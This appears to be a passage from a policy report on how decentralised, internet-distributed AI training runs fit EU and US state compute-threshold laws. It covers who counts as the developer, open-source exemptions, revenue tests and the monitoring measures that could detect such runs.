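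The mismatch could be larger for a network with 10,000 copies of the model. If drift multiplied the compute needed by six to nine, a run that just crossed California's threshold would match a data-centre run of 1.1e25 to 1.7e25 FLOP.

Crossing a threshold with a weak model is mostly a nuisance, because a provider in the EU could argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and US states impose only light duties on small developers. It is more serious when a capable model stays below the threshold. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP, so individually they are not "frontier models" under any of the three state laws. A network could cross the same threshold with a far less capable model.

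It is also unclear which operations to count. In an average round, Covenant-72B's validator used updates from only 16.9 of the 24.4 participants. If the others did as much work, the whole network performed about 6.9e23 FLOP, 44 per cent more than the usual formula gives. The three state laws cover the computing power used to train a model, but leave open whether that includes rejected work. Including it could change the total for Teutonic-I severalfold, because the organisers rejected more than nine in ten of the competitors' versions.

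The rules also differ in how they count low-precision operations. The state laws count each integer or floating-point operation once, so a developer can't reduce the total by using 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues would convert operations to their 16-bit equivalent and use the higher of that figure and the plain total. Under their rule, training on older home cards with 32-bit numbers would reach the limit about twice as fast.

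### Who counts as the developer

Hundreds of strangers may contribute to a run, but few if any of them choose the data, design the model or publish the result. The Commission's guidelines put responsibility on whoever organises the work. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that when different actors develop a model for a consortium or collaborative, the provider is typically the coordinator. The consortium itself may be the provider, depending on the facts and on what its members have agreed. A website does not become the provider merely by hosting the model.

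Consilience is a fairly easy case because officials would have a named organisation to contact. Nous Research organised the run and approved every participant, while the Psyche Foundation published the model. Under the guidelines, an organisation that has a model developed for it and puts it on the market is the provider. The foundation would be the likely provider if Nous trained the model on its behalf. Otherwise, the provider would probably be Nous.

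Anyone could contribute to training Covenant-72B, but Covenant AI alone controlled the run. It chose the training data, set the schedule and released the models under the open-source Apache licence. If a similar run crossed 1e25 FLOP, its organiser would be the obvious provider. Covenant AI left Bittensor a few weeks after the release, but leaving would not obviously have ended its responsibility for a model it had already released.

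The US laws reach a similar result with different wording. They define a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training", which fits an organiser well. In California and New York, that person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. An organiser could argue that the participants used the computing power, since the hardware was theirs. That argument seems weak if the organiser wrote the software and arranged the payments, but no court appears to have considered it.

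Individual participants are unlikely to qualify on their own. If 1,000 of them shared a run of 1e26 FLOP equally, each would contribute 1e23, a thousandth of the threshold. But New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Members of a club who agree to train a model together could fit that description. Strangers who join through a blockchain, for pay, and never speak to each other fit it much less clearly. California's law does not define the term.

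Location is another uncertainty for permissionless runs. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A single server in Buffalo might bring a worldwide run under the law, and the organiser might not know the server was there. The law exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, so a network made up only of such institutions would face less legal risk.

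### Runs with no organiser, or many

Responsibility would be hardest to assign in a full peer-to-peer network. Kryś and colleagues describe current networks as centralised in that a server may combine the updates, or an organisation may assign and supervise the work. In a full peer-to-peer network, the participants' software would do both jobs. They found in 2025 that no training system worked this way yet, although some developers were aiming for it. They warn that such a network might offer "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

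Even then, somebody would have to write the software and start the run, and would arguably have "initiated the training" under the US laws. EU law would be harder to apply if the finished model existed on thousands of participants' computers and nobody offered it under their own name.

Contests like Teutonic-I raise a different difficulty, because many people train the same model in turn. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model becomes its provider if the modification significantly changes it. The Commission assumes this is the case when the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original model. If ten successive winners each added 30 per cent to the total, they would multiply the model's training compute nearly 14-fold without any of them exceeding the one-third threshold. The Commission could still treat the contest's organiser as the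 coordinator of a collaborative, which would probably be the more sensible reading.

The one-third rule also applies to a network that starts from someone else's open model, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4e24 FLOP, so a network would become the provider of its own version after about 1.3e24 FLOP of further training, nearly three times Covenant-72B's total. If the network could not determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold would, according to Freshfields, be a third of 1e25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 1e23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. INTELLECT-1 used nearly twice that last amount.

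The US laws are less clear about modified models. Suppose a network adds 2e25 FLOP to an open model that took 9e25. The total is above 1e26, but the network supplied less than a fifth of it. The wording in California and New York suggests that a developer must have used 1e26 FLOP itself, although the same laws count the original training run toward a model's total. A draft of the Illinois law addressed this by making people who modify a model responsible only if they met the definition for their own version. It also did not hold the original developer responsible for versions made by unaffiliated people. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed deleting that passage, and the final law does not contain it.

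### Open-source exemptions

Most internet-distributed projects publish their models, which reduces their duties in the EU. The Commission's guidelines clarify exemptions for models with a free and open-source licence, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). Under the AI Act, the provider of such a model does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, as long as the parameters and information about the model's design and use are public. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

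Covenant-72B would probably qualify for the exemption. A model built with Pluralis's method for preventing copying would not, because the method is designed to stop anyone from obtaining the complete parameters. The exemption also excludes models that providers charge for, so a network that paid its contributors from a model's earnings would probably lose it.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, however open they are. An open network that crossed 1e25 FLOP would therefore have to produce the documentation it was previously exempt from, and also meet the safety duties for models with systemic risk.

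None of the three US laws exempts open models. Under California's law, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, and it must publish a transparency report by then. Sharing a model mainly to develop it does not count as deployment, so participants could exchange copies during training. But an organiser that published intermediate versions of its model, as Covenant AI did, would have to publish a report with the first version it released after the run passed 1e26 FLOP. Companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

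### Developers without revenue

The US laws place their heaviest duties on only "large frontier developers", those that, together with any companies they control or that control them, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report summaries of their risk assessments. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to pay for an independent audit every year.

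No internet-distributed project appears to be close to that revenue. Investment does not count as revenue, and the coins that Bittensor pays for work go largely to participants. The laws do not specify how to value such coins, but this hardly matters at present because renting the hardware for Covenant-72B would have cost only about $1.6 million. A foundation that gave its models away could train a model well above 1e26 FLOP and still count as a small developer.

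It would have to publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but the report would not have to include any assessment of catastrophic risk. It would have to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injured someone, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. It could not make seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff for reporting dangers. That last protection would not cover most contributors to an open network, because they are not employees.

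The main fines in California and New York, which can reach at least $1 million, apply only to large frontier developers. The Illinois law had the same limit while it was still a bill. A small developer that ignored its duties under these laws would not face such a fine. The EU's thresholds have no revenue test, so a network with no income would still have to meet the systemic-risk duties above 1e25 FLOP.

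In New York and Illinois, the legal definition of a "person" might let officials treat all the participants as one group and add up their revenues, though neither law makes clear whether they should. If they did, a single large cloud company could push the total over $500 million, so participants would have a strong reason to avoid any network that a large company had joined.

California's legislators left small developers out to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. They acknowledged that these companies' models might later become dangerous and that the state might then need another law. By 1 January 2027 and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

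## Whether rules based on compute thresholds would still work

Compute thresholds depend on developers adding up their own training compute and reporting it honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and found that none had an independent technical way to check the figures or detect unreported runs. Officials have had a rough substitute, because frontier runs take place in very large buildings that use a lot of electricity, but training over the internet doesn't need such a building.

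### Why regulators chose compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that hardware is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They give four reasons:

- Large runs are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.
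- Chips are excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- Compute is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up their speeds.
- The supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only one company, ASML, produces.

Officials regulate most products when people sell or use them, but a finished AI model is easy to copy and hard to trace. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and concludes that governments should intervene before a dangerous model exists. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Scher and colleagues.

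Training over the internet weakens detectability the most. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so INTELLECT-1's fourteen nodes drew about 140 kilowatts in total, spread over three continents. Sastry and colleagues warned in early 2024 that decentralised training could make compute harder to detect, but they considered training across large numbers of gaming cards technically infeasible then. Pluralis did it in 2025, though only for a model with 7.5 billion parameters.

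Whether someone can be cut off from computing power depends on the hardware they use. A cloud company can cut off a customer who rents its chips, even if the rest of the training run takes place elsewhere, but nobody can do that to the owner of a gaming PC, and there are far too many gaming PCs to track. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule limited to them would affect very few people.

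Officials can still calculate a run's compute if the organisers publish the model's size and token count, because the calculation doesn't depend on where the chips are. Counting chips and hours is harder when participants join and leave and the organisers reject some of their work.

The chip supply chain stays as concentrated as before. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful because low-communication training changes how developers can use chips but doesn't reduce the number they need. A scattered network needs more chips than a data centre to train an equally good model, because its copies of the model diverge during training.

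### Runs that are hard to find or switch off

Kryś and colleagues nevertheless worry about dangers such as "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run between several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. Low-communication methods make this more practical. Officials would find it difficult to detect unless the companies shared information, and Kryś and colleagues think work on customer checks is progressing too slowly. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

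Jaime Sevilla concludes in an essay for Epoch AI that if officials enforce rules by finding large data centres, they cannot reach models that people can train without one. The compute used in the largest internet-distributed run therefore sets a practical minimum for a regulatory threshold. Based on Covenant-72B, that minimum is about 5e23 FLOP, still well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

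Stopping a run could also become harder. Officials can order the owner of a data centre to switch it off, but a full peer-to-peer network would reorganise itself when a machine dropped out and accept replacements. If such a network also ran the finished model, there would be no obvious way to switch that off either. Kryś and colleagues found that people who build decentralised networks recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. They also argue that releasing a model's parameters does less to spread its capabilities than such a network would, because serving many users still takes specialised chips in large clusters.

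*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI models in use, describes a similar difficulty. Many small sites running models could together use as much compute as one frontier deployment, though each would be too small to detect. As a fallback, the study proposes governing the chips themselves.

So far, though, the large networks have had people in charge who could stop them. Either Covenant AI or Cloudflare, whose storage every update passed through, could have halted the Covenant-72B run. Nobody can recall Covenant-72B now that its parameters are public, but the same is true of open models trained in data centres, such as DeepSeek's. A peer-to-peer network would pose a new problem if it could keep training stronger models after its founders had left. It would still need participants willing to supply expensive chips.

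### Frontier models that take less compute

Compute rules may face a more immediate problem unrelated to distributed training. The day after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP, backslashN called this "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040 while making all AI research public. As backslashN understands the plan, publishing the research would be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier models take less compute than the planners assumed, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan allows for, so a pause could not last as long.

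Vladimir Nesov replied that whether compute thresholds would still work depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP to train, and methods developed since then are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 1e26 FLOP.

That is about 200 times what Covenant-72B used, so today's networks still could not train a frontier model, even with the disclosure. The disclosure matters more for conventional data centres. With 8-bit numbers and chips running at 30 per cent of peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 1e26 FLOP in under two days, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s could do it in about 100 days. A site with 20,000 H100s is still hard to hide, but inspectors would have many more places to check than if every frontier run needed a gigawatt data centre.

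### Why the largest developers should remain visible

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both study compute governance, think people exaggerate the threat from distributed training. Their argument appears in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025). They say only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even across many sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases. Companies that rent out chips know who their large customers are, and could share information to uncover anyone who split a run among several providers. The article adds that the sites would be too big to build in secret and the fibre-optic cables between them would be conspicuous.

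The argument about cables applies to companies that link their own data centres, but not to Covenant-72B, whose participants used ordinary internet connections. The argument about ownership has held up better, since five companies own more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute and their share grew between 2024 and 2025. Decentralised projects also have much less money. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the most prominent decentralised training start-ups had raised about $145 million in total. A run as large as Grok 4's would cost more than ten times that at the price estimated for Covenant-72B.

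Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models runs above existing thresholds as feasible on dispersed hardware, but at steeply rising cost.

Transformer's article also cautions that reinforcement learning requires less communication than pretraining, so companies might come to need fewer giant sites and less fibre. That would make their runs harder to monitor. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 has since shown that much of reinforcement learning can run over the internet. But a frontier developer would still need a very large number of chips, and for now the same few companies own most of them.

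Whether compute thresholds would still work depends on what the rules are for. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between the most capable models of the day and a fixed level of capability. As long as more compute produces better models, a small number of developers will build the best ones, and officials can find them. Reaching a fixed level of capability takes less compute every year, so more people can do it.

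Suppose internet-distributed runs grow fivefold a year again, and better methods make training three times as efficient each year. A network would then close in on any fixed target by a factor of 15 a year. The time it needed to match a model that took 1e26 FLOP in 2026 would be

ln(200) ÷ ln(5 × 3) ≈ 2 years

Drift between copies of the model and slow adoption of new methods could add several months. If the frontier's compute also grew fivefold a year, the same network would never catch up.

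California's law could still achieve most of its purpose in this situation, because it mainly requires the strongest developers to be open about their safety practices. The same is not true of a treaty meant to keep a dangerous capability from existing anywhere. Barnett, who wants governments to be able to enforce such a treaty, accepts that comprehensive monitoring may not suit rules based on legal liability or company reports.

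### Projects that publish and developers who hide

The networks that have set records so far are easy to find. Prime Intellect and Nous Research run public platforms, Pluralis has a dashboard, and Epoch AI estimated the speed of Covenant AI's network from outside. These projects need publicity to attract participants and investors. An official could also check Covenant-72B's training compute more easily than Grok 4's, because Covenant AI published the necessary figures.

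Some developers openly want to break up the concentration of compute that makes compute-based regulation possible. Toth and Oprisa write that a decentralised training protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly", because networks of smaller participants could then train capable models. They regard this concentration as a political problem in its own right.

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall, but they see benefits. It could spread economic and political power more widely and let people train models on private data without sharing it. They suggest judging such networks by how much risk they add to what already exists. If the networks stay far behind the frontier and society develops good defences, governments may not need to intervene.

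A developer who wants to hide a training run cannot advertise for participants, and so loses access to other people's hardware, the main advantage of a permissionless network. The developer would have to obtain all the chips alone and still accept the lost efficiency of training over slow connections. A wealthy company or a government fits this description better than a group of volunteers does. Barnett's concerns about untracked hardware are mostly about cases like this, including smuggled chips and military data centres that governments may not want to open to inspectors.

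### What the proposed remedies would cost

Chip registries are aimed mainly at hidden training runs. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips. Barnett also wants governments to identify existing stockpiles, and proposes that new chips should work only if they can securely confirm their location. A registry of data-centre chips would have covered the hardware behind Covenant-72B, because every participant needed at least eight B200s, but not the gaming cards that people lent to Pluralis.

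New chips are much easier to register than old ones because they come from a few factories, but about 20 million H100-equivalents had already left those factories by the end of 2025. Registries also hold sensitive commercial and military information that could leak. Barnett also suggests restricting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. That would keep chips where officials can monitor them, but it would give the largest cloud companies even more control. Sastry and colleagues count the concentration of power among the main risks of governing compute.

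Customer checks by cloud companies need less new technology. The United States introduced identity checks for foreign customers in a 2023 executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025. Ansari describes another proposal, in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

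However, a threshold designed for frontier runs would miss the participants in an internet-distributed run. Covenant-72B's training run used 1/200 of the compute needed to reach California's threshold, and a typical participant supplied about a seventeenth of the run's computing power at any one time. To detect such participants, companies would have to combine their records or check much smaller customers, and either would reduce privacy.

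The table shows how ready Ansari considers five ways of monitoring compute, and what each could reveal about an internet-distributed run.

| Measure | Ansari's rating | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now | Chips rented from each company |
| Software that recognises AI training | Deployable now with cooperative customers | Servers that are probably training a model |
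| Identity checks on customers | Near-term | Who rents the chips |
| Electricity monitoring | Deployable now for coarse detection | Little, because each site is small |
| Operation counters built into chips | Needs research and development | How much each chip has computed |

In tests on ten types of model, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work, and it is less accurate when several companies host parts of the same run. Counters built into chips would give better totals, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

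Lawmakers could also lower the thresholds. If training becomes r times as efficient each year, a threshold has to fall tenfold every ln(10) ÷ ln(r) years to keep covering the same capability. That is every 2.1 years if efficiency grows threefold a year, and every 1.3 years if it grows sixfold. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold, which would require a tenfold cut every seven months.

Lower thresholds would cover many more conventional developers as well as the networks. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028. According to Ansari, some researchers have recommended raising that threshold to 1e26. A treaty would also have to cover smaller clusters as methods improved, which Barnett acknowledges would make monitoring harder and more intrusive. Eventually the treaty would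 reach home computers, which Sastry and colleagues want to exclude.

Barnett proposes slowing the process by restricting research on distributed training and on more capable AI in general. Such restrictions would also affect conventional developers such as Google, which is using the same research to make training in its own data centres more resistant to breakdowns.

Triggers based on capability, such as pretraining loss, would avoid some of these problems. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But pretraining loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had the same loss despite very different scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

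Compute thresholds can miss large gains in capability that take little extra compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Counting it would have added little to the total, even though o1 was much more capable than GPT-4o.

Testing the models directly would have revealed the improvement. It would also work well for open networks that publish intermediate versions of their models, because anyone can download and test those versions. But officials cannot test a model they don't know about, and a finished model may already be public by the time they test it. Barnett also warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

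Compute thresholds can be combined with tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to select models for closer examination, and updating the thresholds and adding other measures over time. If a weak internet-distributed model crossed the threshold, tests could show that it needed no further restrictions. A capable model below the threshold would still be missed, so the threshold would have to be low enough to include models that might be dangerous.

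Another option is to monitor how companies use all their compute rather than the size of each run. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that frontier companies regularly report how much compute they spend on AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The reports would include experiments that a single-run threshold leaves out. Lifland acknowledges that a company could get around almost any such agreement by using compute that nobody effectively monitors. Internet-distributed networks could supply some of that compute, but not much at their present size. The network that trained Covenant-72B ran at roughly 1/9,000 of the speed of Colossus 2.
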